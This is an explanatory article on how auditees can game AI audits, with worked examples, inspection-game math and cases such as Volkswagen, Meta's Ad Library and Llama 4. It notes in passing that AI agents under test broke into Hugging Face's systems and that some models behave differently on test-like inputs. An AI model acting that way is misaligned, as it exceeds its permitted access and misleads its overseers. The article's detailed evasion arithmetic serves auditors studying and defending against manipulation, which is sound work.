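# Gaming an AI audit: whether auditees comply in good faith, and how compliance can be checked

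## How an audit of an AI system works and how it can be gamed

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company that runs it, against a stated expectation: that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, for instance, or that a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack. Recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union have added to the momentum for making audits, or assessments like them, compulsory, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

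Three parties have a stake in an audit. The auditee is the company or public body whose system is being audited; research papers also call it the platform, the provider or the developer. The users are the people the system serves or makes decisions about. The auditor checks whether the system meets the expectation for all users. The auditor may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or even a group of users, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

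An AI auditor mostly has to ask the company for the answers, the model and the documents, whereas a food inspector can take a carton of milk off a shop shelf and send it to a laboratory. The company usually knows that an audit is under way, and it may gain from looking better than it is. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the company's cooperation, so that cooperation also needs to be checked.

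An audit begins with a claim the company has made ("we did not train this model on medical records") or a rule it has to obey. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. The auditor gathers evidence by querying the system, reading documents or interviewing staff, and then compares the evidence with a standard. For a statistical claim, the auditor usually picks a measure and a threshold, and the system fails if the measure crosses the threshold. The auditor then writes a report, which may go to the public, a regulator or the company's board, often with a shorter version for outsiders.

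### What the auditor can reach

Black-box access means that the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means that the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs) and the internal signals it computes while producing an answer. Definitions of "grey-box" access, which lies in between, differ. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, instructions and tool records of a working system, but not to any of its weights. Its definition of white-box access also includes the training data and training pipeline. The term "grey-box access"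 is therefore of little use in an audit report without a list of what the auditor had access to.

None of this shows who approved a release or what they knew at the time. To find that out, an auditor needs records and access to people. The sources that Brundage and colleagues list include board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, logs of computing use, formal interviews and casual conversations with employees. Auditors also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

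Deeper access to a model helps with some audit tasks more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals those networks could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. When the task was to measure a gap between two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than seeing the internals. When the task was to spot answers that a developer had swapped, seeing the internals was decisive. The audited models were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, 1,650 for one test and 1,500 for the other. The results are a good reason to ask which kind of access a given audit needs, but a weak guide to how much access a regulator should demand from a large company.

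### A lender and 400 applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans. A regulator sends the lender 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, A and B, and asks for the model's decision on each. These applications are the audit set, the queries on which the regulator will base its verdict. This is a black-box audit because the regulator sees only the answers.

The model approves 120 applicants from group A and 90 from group B. The regulator computes the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

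gap = 120/200 − 90/200 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

It also needs a tolerance, the largest gap at which the lender still passes. Suppose it sets this at 0.10, or ten percentage points, in either direction. The lender fails because its gap is fifteen points. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) writes the same rule as |d| ≤ ε, where d is the gap on the audit set and ε is the tolerance.

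Researchers like this measure because it is simple and does not require knowing which applicants would have repaid. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call it the easiest fairness measure for a company to manipulate. The gap depends only on how many people in each group are approved, so a lender can shrink it by reporting a few more approvals in group B.

### Good faith and four ways of departing from it

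The lender acts in good faith if the 400 decisions it returns are the ones its working system would give the same people on an ordinary day, it hands over the records it really keeps, and it does nothing to steer the result. Good faith is separate from fairness. A lender that truthfully reports a gap of fifteen points acts in good faith even though it fails the audit, and a lender with the same gap could pass by falsely reporting eight. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore give the auditor two tests to run on the answers, one for fairness and one for honesty. The honesty test is much harder because the auditor never sees the decisions that ordinary customers get.

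The crudest way to game an audit is to answer its queries falsely. For example, a lender's model rejects an applicant, but the lender reports an approval to the regulator. Changing a few answers may be enough to improve the audit result, and the lender does not have to change the model. Goyal and colleagues tested a variant in which the developer reports the model's real output for a different input. Both methods require the auditee to know which queries come from the auditor, which is often easy because regulators commonly have to give notice of an audit.

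A lender can also change the model instead of altering its answers. It might run a more lenient model on the server that the regulator queries and a stricter one for customers, so the regulator gets genuine outputs from the wrong model. It can also swap models after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a company that shows a fair model during the audit and then installs a more accurate but less fair one. Because the auditor may repeat its queries, the new model has to agree with the old one on every query in the audit set. For the lender, this means the new model must give the same answers for 400 applicants but can differ on everyone else.

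An auditee can also behave differently under audit to save money, even where fairness is not at issue. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a seller of access to a language model might serve a cheaper, compressed version part of the time, and do so less often when incoming queries look like a test.

Selective disclosure is harder to identify, because everything the auditor receives may be genuine. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. Our lender could train fifty such models, test each one and show the regulator only the most convenient. If it chooses a model by its results on the kind of applicants it expects in the audit, the gap will tend to be wider among other applicants.

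Chou and colleagues call this "soft" manipulation, and by their analysis even an audit with full access to code and training data would not detect it. The regulator can rerun the code and will get the same model it was shown, but the file has no record of the other forty-nine models. The same audit would expose "hard" manipulation, in which the developer edits the finished model's parameters directly. To detect the search, the auditor needs a search plan that the lender filed beforehand. All this assumes that the developer is afraid of being caught in an outright lie. A developer without that fear could also falsify the file.

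Selection can also happen at the level of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the same company.

The last form is control over what the auditor may see or publish. Developers of the most advanced models usually grant inside access under individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. For example, in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra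 and Greenblatt, 2026) that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total and that the scope was limited to seven specific questions. They could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

This is not evidence that OpenAI acted in bad faith. The investigators took no payment from the company, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But outsiders have to take the investigators' word for that. A company with something to hide could use the same terms to keep a damaging question out of scope without falsifying any answers.

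### Wrong results without manipulation

Staff may send the wrong file, or someone may change a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues distinguish error (unintentional misstatement) from fraud (intentional deception), and they expect lighter audits to find some errors but to be less likely to find fraud.

Chance also affects the result. If the regulator draws its 400 applicants at random, the measured gap has a standard error of about five percentage points. Even if nobody cheats, a lender whose true gap is six points will then fail about one time in five, and one whose true gap is fourteen points will pass about as often.

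*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to distinguish a switch of models from an honest change of settings, which can look similar. The test raised an alarm 8% of the time when the operator of a language model slightly changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. A real substitution produced a score about thirteen times as high. Among the temperature changes, only an extreme one that removed the randomness altogether stood out.

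Some models behave differently when the input looks like a test, although their developers never intended it. The auditor then gets a misleading result from an auditee acting in good faith. A developer who has noticed the difference and does not tell the auditor is engaging in selective disclosure.

### Finding false records by random checks

Suppose that a fraction f of the lender's records is false. The auditor picks one at random and examines it, and the chance that this record is sound is 1 − f. If the auditor picks k records independently, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

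1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 1%, the auditor has only an 18% chance of finding something with 20 checks, but a 95% chance with 299. To have the same 95% chance, it needs 59 checks if f is 5% and 2,995 if f is 0.1%, or roughly three divided by f. The size of a large archive hardly matters, so 299 checks work as well on a million loan files as on a hundred thousand. A small archive requires fewer checks because the auditor never has to draw the same record twice. If four of the 400 answers in the lender's audit are false, 211 checks give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one.

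An auditor who checks 299 records and finds none that are false can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of all the records are false, but even that few may be enough to change the audit's verdict. Finding a false record also does not show that anyone made it false deliberately.

The formula also depends on two conditions, one of which is that the auditee cannot predict the sample. A lender that knows which 299 files the regulator will open can tidy those and leave the rest. Godinot and colleagues (2026) include this risk in the formula for canaries, which are audit queries whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. If q is the chance that the auditee fails to recognise a canary, and m of the n answers are false, the probability that k canaries catch at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k. With 1% of answers false, 299 canaries catch the lender 91% of the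 time if q is 0.8, and never if q is zero.

The other condition is that the auditor can recognise a false record. An invoice may contradict a bank statement, but "approved" next to applicant 212 looks the same whether the model produced it or a compliance officer typed it. If the auditor notices only half of the false records it examines, 299 checks at f = 1% give a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. If it notices none, more checks will not help. The regulator needs a record the lender cannot rewrite, such as the refusal letter applicant 212 received when she applied last spring.

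## Why an auditee might game an audit, and documented cases

A lender that can falsify its answers will not necessarily do so. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating an offence as a calculation: the offender weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues recount in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). For an audit, let G be what the auditee gains by gaming it, p the probability that somebody finds out, and F what the auditee then loses. Gaming pays when

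G > p × F

Suppose our lender would have to spend $3 million, in retraining and lost business, to close its gap honestly. If the regulator catches it cheating, it loses $20 million in fines, compensation and departing customers. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $2 million, so cheating leaves the lender $1 million better off on average. The break-even chance of detection is 15% (3/20). It drops to 13% if the lender also has to close the gap after being caught, because the loss is then $23 million. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies have removed people's data from their AI systems, includes a cost of this kind.

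In theory, doubling the fine deters the lender as much as doubling the chance of detection, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) prioritizes detection, partly because automated checks can improve it at almost no extra cost. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 internal controls each year and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given faulty control is 32% in one year and 69% over three. The 69% figure assumes that the auditor picks the eight afresh each year. If it always inspected the same eight, the three-year chance would be 40%.

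Companies do make such calculations. Reuters reported in December 2025, based on internal Meta documents, that the company had estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and had decided to do so only where the law required it. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Breaches were also fairly easy to find because ads are public. An equally large fine could achieve much less if a regulator had to rely on a lender's own answers.

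### The inspection game

So far p has been fixed, but the regulator chooses how often to inspect, and the lender takes that into account when deciding what to do. Game theorists have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications that now include accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

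Suppose a thorough check costs the regulator $1 million and always exposes gaming. The regulator puts the harm from undetected gaming at $10 million, and a check would prevent all of it. Each cell below gives the lender's result first and the regulator's second, in millions of dollars.

| | Regulator checks | Regulator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Lender answers honestly | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Lender games the audit | −17, −1 | 3, −10 |

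No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator never checks, the lender games the audit. That gives the regulator a reason to check, which makes honesty the lender's better choice. Once the lender is honest, the regulator would rather skip the check and save its million. The only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone) is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random between its options.

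Let p be the probability that the regulator checks and q the probability that the lender games the audit. The lender gets 0 from honesty and −17p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 20p, from gaming. If either were larger, the lender would always choose it, so in equilibrium the two must be equal:

3 − 20p = 0, so p = 0.15

The regulator gets −1 from checking and −10q from not checking. These must also be equal:

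−10q = −1, so q = 0.10

In a large population of lenders, q can also represent the share who cheat. Some cheating persists because checking is worthwhile only if enough lenders cheat. If fewer than one in ten did, the expected harm would be smaller than the cost of a check, so the regulator would stop checking and cheating would become profitable again.

A heavier penalty does not change how often the lender cheats. If the lender stands to lose $40 million, the regulator needs to check only 7.5% of the time, but the lender still cheats 10% of the time, because q depends only on the regulator's costs. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) credits the argument to George Tsebelis, who applied it to criminal justice. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar tension when one AI model checks another's work, because heavier penalties for bad answers also weaken the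 checker's incentive to inspect them.

Tsebelis's result depends on the regulator gaining nothing from a larger fine. In the model that Kolokoltsov and colleagues use, the inspector keeps the fines. The violation rate is c/(λ(l + f)), where c is the cost of an inspection, λ the chance that it catches a violator, l the violator's profit and f the fine. A larger fine reduces violations in this model because it makes inspection more profitable.

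*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) compares an inspection game model with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In the model, inspectors check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the actual figures came close to that. The fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of it. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

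### Why a fixed schedule fails

If a regulator makes its thorough check every March, p is 1 in March and 0 for the rest of the year, so the lender needs to be honest only in March. Even without a published calendar, an auditee can often count the visits, and once the auditor has used up its budget for the year, nothing deters gaming until the next year. In the model in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), once the inspections run out, the inspected party violates the rules in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it had planned.

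*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that files twelve reports, four of which the auditor examines. When the company knew which four, it reported those honestly and inflated the other eight by five percentage points, and the auditor never caught it. Choosing the four at random did not help unless the auditor also kept the choice secret. With a random, secret choice, in all 30 runs the auditor caught a company that inflated every report. It also caught a company that tried to guess the schedule.

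Stepping up audits after a suspicious result did not help either, because a company that knew the basic schedule never produced one. Burnat and Davidson also found a way to beat an auditor that examines every round. If a company bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the margin the auditor allows for chance widens from about 3 points to nearly 10, enough to hide a five-point exaggeration. Requiring at least 500 cases catches this at the first audit, but would also flag an honest company that has only a few hundred. The simulated auditor has the true figure at every audit, so these detection rates are optimistic for a real auditor.

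The regulator does better to announce the probability of an inspection but keep the dates secret. Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, considers an inspector who publicly commits to letting a random device decide each time whether to inspect. Suppose our regulator commits to checking 16% of the time. Gaming now earns the lender 3 − 20 × 0.16, or −$0.2 million, so the lender is better off being honest every time. The regulator spends $160,000 on average, compared with an expected cost of $1 million in the mixed equilibrium.

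The commitment is hard to sustain because the regulator has to keep paying for checks that find nothing, which makes them an obvious target for budget cuts. A lender that expects the checks to lapse has the same incentives as in the original game. A legal duty to carry out the checks makes the commitment easier to believe.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. Suppose the check catches only 80% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest lenders, who pay the same $20 million. Cheating then raises a checked lender's chance of punishment by only 70 percentage points, so the regulator has to check more than 21% of the time to make honesty the better choice.

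### Reasons to comply honestly

Some officials have objected to arms-control models that assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that to show compliance is a state's best choice, one must work out what the state would gain by cheating. The same is true of companies, and for many of them cheating will turn out not to be worth it.

Reputation gives auditees one reason to game an audit. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that passing an audit makes investors and customers more confident in a company, while failing one can damage its reputation and cost it money. But a pass obtained by gaming earns the same confidence until someone exposes it. Reputation therefore encourages honesty mainly when gaming is likely to be exposed, and may otherwise encourage gaming by making a pass more valuable.

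Legal liability works in a similar way, though concealment can make a company's position much worse. A lender that reports a fifteen-point gap has a compliance problem, but if it knowingly reports a false figure of eight points, it may also face a fraud case, on top of any fine under the audit law.

Staff may also reveal the cheating. Falsifying an audit usually takes more than one person to recognise the auditor's queries, change the answers and sign the report, and any of them may object, resign or keep evidence. Their incentives can also differ from the company's. A manager whose bonus depends on passing may want to cheat even when the company can expect to lose by it, and an engineer who would take the blame may refuse even when the company can expect to gain.

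Finally, the company needs to know how its system behaves. A lender that turns away good customers in group B loses their business, and falsifying the results it gives the regulator doesn't recover that business. The lender will probably want an accurate figure for internal use, which creates a record that contradicts the one it gave the regulator.

### Volkswagen and the Ad Library: deliberate gaming

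In the best-known case, which predates the current wave of AI audits, Volkswagen spent several years selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The emission controls worked fully only during the test. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

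Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from some of the cars on the road and published the discrepancy in 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About eleven million cars worldwide had the software. The company apologised, its chief executive resigned, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Given losses on that scale, the staff responsible must have either thought discovery very unlikely or never weighed the consequences.

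The documents behind the Reuters investigation describe another deliberate effort. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about the large number of scam ads. As a simple test of how well Meta dealt with them, they searched its Ad Library, a public, searchable database of Facebook and Instagram ads. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched to find such ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that the purpose was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

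Within a few months their searches found no scam ads for four days running. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the compulsory identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries and added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads was not misleading. He said the company deleted them from both the library and its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

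Meta's deletions presumably spared some people from fraud. But Meta first removed scam ads from the searches that regulators were likely to run, so the number left in those searches was not a reliable guide to the number on the platform. Godinot and colleagues therefore treat the case as an example of audit manipulation. It is less clear-cut than Volkswagen's, because no regulator had ordered a formal audit and Meta falsified no answers, but the staff's own description of their purpose shows that it was deliberate.

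### Facebook's feed and Llama 4: disputed intent

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether Facebook's feed algorithm was making users more polarised. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users and compared them with users who kept the ranked feed. The results, published in *Science* in 2023, showed little effect on political attitudes.

But Facebook had changed the ranked feed during the experiment, introducing dozens of emergency measures after the election to reduce the spread of unreliable news. In 2024, researchers led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that the comparison group had therefore seen unusually little unreliable news, and that the results might not hold for Facebook's feed at other times. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the episode as an example of an algorithm behaving differently before and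 during an audit.

Facebook had said publicly in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps against election misinformation, and it had an obvious reason to do so that was unrelated to the study. On the public evidence, this looks more like a failure to protect the experiment than an attempt to rig it, though the damage to the study is the same either way. It would help to know whether the staff who changed the feed knew about the experiment, and whether they told the academics about the change.

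The dispute over Llama 4, a family of language models that Meta released in April 2025, concerns its ranking on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place. The version that developers could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena later ranked it.

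Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and said that it routinely tested custom variants. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and tightened its own rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. That supports the suspicion that Meta chose the version for its score, though the mention in the announcement makes it unlikely that Meta meant to hide the substitution.

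Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena in the months before the release. LMArena replied that its policy on pre-release testing was public and open to every developer.

Private testing is an ordinary part of development, but it can distort a score. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a random error of about ten points, the highest score will on average be about twenty points too high. Fresh votes on the winning model would remove that error, but they would not show that the company had selected the model for what LMArena's voters like, which may differ from what its customers need. Chou and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "soft" manipulation. Whether it counts as bad faith depends largely on whether the rules allowed it and what the company disclosed.

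### Facebook's incomplete data: error

Social Science One, a data-sharing programme, gave academics access to Facebook data on how people share and read links. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that these data did not match a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content. The academics' data left out the roughly half of Facebook's American users whose political leanings the company could not determine. The omission undermined research already under way or complete. Facebook apologised, called it a technical error and promised to correct the data.

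No evidence of a motive has emerged. Leaving out the least political users would, if anything, make Facebook's audience look more political than it was, and Facebook had no apparent reason to want that. But the dataset looked official and plausible, and it was large even with half the country's users missing, so the researchers could not have told from the files whether the omission was deliberate.

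### Why these cases give no base rate

The documented cases can't show whether gaming is common or rare. The base rate is the number of audits that companies gamed, including those where nobody noticed, divided by the number they could have gamed, and nobody knows either number. For example, five known cases suggest about ten in all if half of gamed audits come to light, but about five hundred if one in a hundred does.

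Brundage and colleagues conclude from other industries that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They also draw a lesson about auditors' independence from Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts for years. An auditor paid by the company it examines may prefer not to look too hard. A clean audit record is therefore weak evidence that a company has not cheated.

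The known cases are not a representative sample either. Four of the five involve Meta. This may reflect Meta's conduct, but academics also study its platforms closely, Reuters obtained a large set of its internal documents, and it released Llama 4 for anyone to download and compare. A company that shares no data with researchers and releases no models would be much less likely to appear on the list.

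The cases show that large, closely watched companies can game a test. Each case came to light through evidence from outside the test that the company's figures were meant to satisfy. Researchers drove Volkswagen's cars on real roads, journalists read Meta's internal documents, and a user of Facebook's data compared them with another Facebook report. Outside academics re-examined the feed, and developers could download Llama 4 and try it.

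## How little an auditee must change when it recognises the queries

Meta's staff only had to remove the scam ads in Japan that regulators were likely to find. A company that recognises an auditor's queries has the same advantage, and simple arithmetic shows how large that advantage is in a fairness audit.

### Counting the false answers

Our lender has a gap of 0.15, against a tolerance of 0.10, with 200 applicants in each group. Suppose it knows which 400 applications come from the regulator and reports some of its decisions falsely. Each refusal in group B reported as an approval, or approval in group A reported as a refusal, narrows the gap in approval rates by 1/200. To hide the excess of 0.05, the lender needs 0.05 × 200 = 10 false answers. For example, it passes if it reports 100 approvals in group B instead of 90.

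Godinot and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule. One false answer changes the gap by one divided by the size of the applicant's group, so it has the most effect in the smaller group. No choice of false answers can narrow the gap faster than that. If d is the true gap on the audit set, ε the tolerance and n_min the size of the smaller group, the number m of false answers the lender needs is at least

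m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

rounded up to a whole number. With 200 applicants in each group, 2 false answers out of 400 hide an excess of 0.01, and 20 hide an excess of 0.10.

The lender can nearly always achieve the formula's minimum, because the smaller group has enough answers to change. If that group is the disadvantaged one, the gap cannot exceed the share of its members whom the lender refused, so there are enough refusals to turn into approvals. If it is the favoured one, there are likewise enough approvals to turn into refusals. The only exception is a tolerance so tight that changing a single answer overshoots it.

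The lender needs to know each applicant's group, which it can often infer from the application. It doesn't need to know the tolerance, because reporting equal approval rates would pass at any tolerance. Doing so would take 30 false answers.

A larger audit set increases the number of false answers the lender needs, but not their share. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the lender would need 100 false answers instead of 10, which is still 2.5% of the total. The larger audit measures the gap more precisely, but each random check is no more likely to expose the lender, because the chance of hitting a false answer depends on that share.

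### Why unequal groups make it easier

Now suppose the 400 applications consist of 360 from group A and 40 from group B, with the same approval rates as before. The lender approves 216 applicants in group A and 18 in group B. One false answer in group B now moves the gap by 0.025, so two false answers, or 0.5% of the total, can hide the excess of 0.05. Hiding an excess of 0.10 takes 4 false answers instead of 20.

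The regulator can avoid this by drawing equal numbers from both groups, even if group B makes up only a tenth of the lender's customers. Godinot and colleagues recommend this. Avoiding the problem is harder when the regulator wants to compare many groups. If it splits 400 queries among ten groups, with 40 queries each, two false answers are again enough to hide an excess of 0.05 between any two of them.

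The researchers also applied their formula to models they had trained on public datasets, assuming each time that the company wanted to hide half its gap. The credit data concern customers who may default on card payments, COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and HateDay is a collection of Twitter posts for testing hate-speech detection.

| Dataset and groups compared | True gap (percentage points) | Audit set | Smaller group | False answers needed |
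|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 | 6,750 | 2,675 | 38 (0.6%) |
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 | 1,389 | 473 | 39 (2.8%) |
| HateDay, by language | 0.8 | 18,225 | 1,519 | 7 (0.04%) |

The figure for HateDay is so low partly because the auditee had little to hide. But even hiding an excess of five points would take only 76 false answers, or 0.4% of the audit set, because the smaller group makes up about 8% of the set. If the two groups were equal in size, it would take false answers to 2.5% of the set.

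### Changing the model after the audit

Instead of giving false answers, a lender can swap its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the audited queries, a requirement known as self-consistency. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposes "manipulation-proof" auditing, which limits what such a swap can achieve.

They assume that the auditor knows what family of models the lender uses, such as linear scoring rules, but not which member of the family. Each answer rules out the models that would have answered differently. Researchers call the set of remaining models the version space. Because the auditor knows the population, it can work out the gap that each remaining model would produce. The difference between the largest and smallest of these gaps is the most the lender can still change its gap. If that difference is 0.10, the auditor can report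 the midpoint between the two and guarantee that the gap will stay within 0.05 of it, whichever remaining model the lender installs.

If the lender declares a simple type of model, the regulator can identify the exact model with few queries. Suppose the lender declares that it approves everyone whose credit score, a whole number from 300 to 850, reaches a certain cutoff. The regulator asks about a score in the middle of the range, then one in the middle of the half that must contain the cutoff, and so on. Ten queries are enough to find the cutoff exactly. After that, the lender cannot change any decision without contradicting an earlier answer or abandoning the type of model it declared.

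Random queries can give an accurate estimate without giving this protection. For example, a company's family of models might allow any pattern of approvals and refusals in a group of 10,000 people. With 24 random queries, an auditor can estimate the group's approval rate to within 25 percentage points with at least 90% confidence. To guarantee that the rate stays within 25 points of the estimate after the audit, the auditor needs at least 5,000 queries, because the company can later change its decision on anyone the auditor did not ask about. Yan and Zhang use an example of this kind to show that protection against later changes can require far more queries than an accurate estimate.

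They also describe the best possible deterministic strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. Let V be the set of models that are still possible. If their range is already narrow enough, the remaining cost is zero. Otherwise it is

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to query x)

For each possible query x, the auditor finds the answer y that would leave it with the most queries still to make, then picks the query for which that number is smallest. No other deterministic strategy can guarantee to finish in fewer queries. But Yan and Zhang also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can even closely approximate this worst-case number of queries.

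In their practical alternative, the auditor guesses a model that fits the answers so far, finds a small set of queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right, and sends them to the company. The audit ends if the answers match the guess. Otherwise, the auditor uses the mismatch to make a better guess. In experiments limited to linear models and small datasets, this method left a narrower range than random sampling with the same number of queries.

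### Flexible models

Clever querying works because one answer can restrict many others. If the lender uses a credit score cutoff and approves someone with a score of 600, it must also approve everyone with 650. A more flexible model need not be so predictable. Godinot and colleagues (2024) consider the extreme case, a family that contains every possible pattern of decisions. They prove that the range after the audit is then

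2 − a − b

where a and b are the shares of groups A and B that the auditor has asked about. (Before the audit the range is 2, because the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1.) It makes no difference which applicants the auditor chose or what the answers were. An auditor that plans its queries carefully can therefore do no better than one that picks the same number from each group at random.

If the lender has 5,000 customers in each group, 200 queries to each group narrow the range of possible gaps only from 2 to 1.92. To be certain of the gap to within 0.10 in either direction, the regulator would have to query 9,000 of the 10,000 customers. The same is true if the regulator doesn't know what type of model the lender uses, because it can't rule out any pattern of decisions.

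Few real models can reproduce every pattern, so the researchers also studied a "dictionary" that memorises decisions for a limited number of people and refuses everyone else. In a simulated population of 1,000, an auditor with 100 queries gained nothing by choosing them well once the dictionary could memorise more than about 70% of the decisions.

They then tested four types of model that companies commonly use on data in tables: linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried about 500 settings on data about students' exam results, criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and people's incomes. Each audit covered a random tenth of the dataset. On the student and income data, the most flexible settings left a range of almost 2, nearly as wide as with no audit. The effect was weaker on the COMPAS data,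 where none of the models could fit arbitrary answers well. Linear models left only a small range on the two larger datasets.

The settings that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, though this was less clear on the student data, which covered only 395 people. An honest lender that only wants good predictions may therefore end up with an auditable model. But a lender that wants to evade the audit can choose a more flexible setting, which lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most of the tests.

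That figure understates how much accuracy a company would lose by cheating, because the researchers compared the most accurate model available under each setting. A model that discriminated as much as the flexible setting allows would decide almost entirely by group and would be much less accurate. The experiments therefore show that a company can choose a type of model that is hard to audit with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can discriminate as much as that type allows with so little loss.

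### How far the gap can grow

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can widen its gap after an audit, even if the auditor chooses its queries perfectly. They assume that the company can install any model that repeats the audited answers. To widen the gap, it has to refuse people it used to approve in the disadvantaged group, or approve people it used to refuse in the favoured group. Let N be the number of people in these two categories, B the number of queries in the audit and s_max the size of the larger group. The gap can then grow by at least

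(N − B) / s_max

or by zero if B is larger than N. Each query can protect at most one of the N decisions, so at least N − B remain open to change. Changing one of them widens the gap by one divided by the size of that person's group, which is at least 1/s_max. If the groups are equal in size, the formula gives the exact maximum.

Suppose the lender has 5,000 customers in each group and approves 3,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, a gap of 0.20. It can widen the gap by approving the 2,000 it refuses in group A and refusing the 2,000 it approves in group B, so N is 4,000. With 400 queries,

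(4,000 − 400) / 5,000 = 0.72

and the gap can grow from 0.20 to 0.92. Without any audit it could have reached 1, so 400 perfectly chosen queries prevent only eight percentage points of the increase. A random 400 would include only about 160 of the decisions that matter, and the gap could reach almost 0.97.

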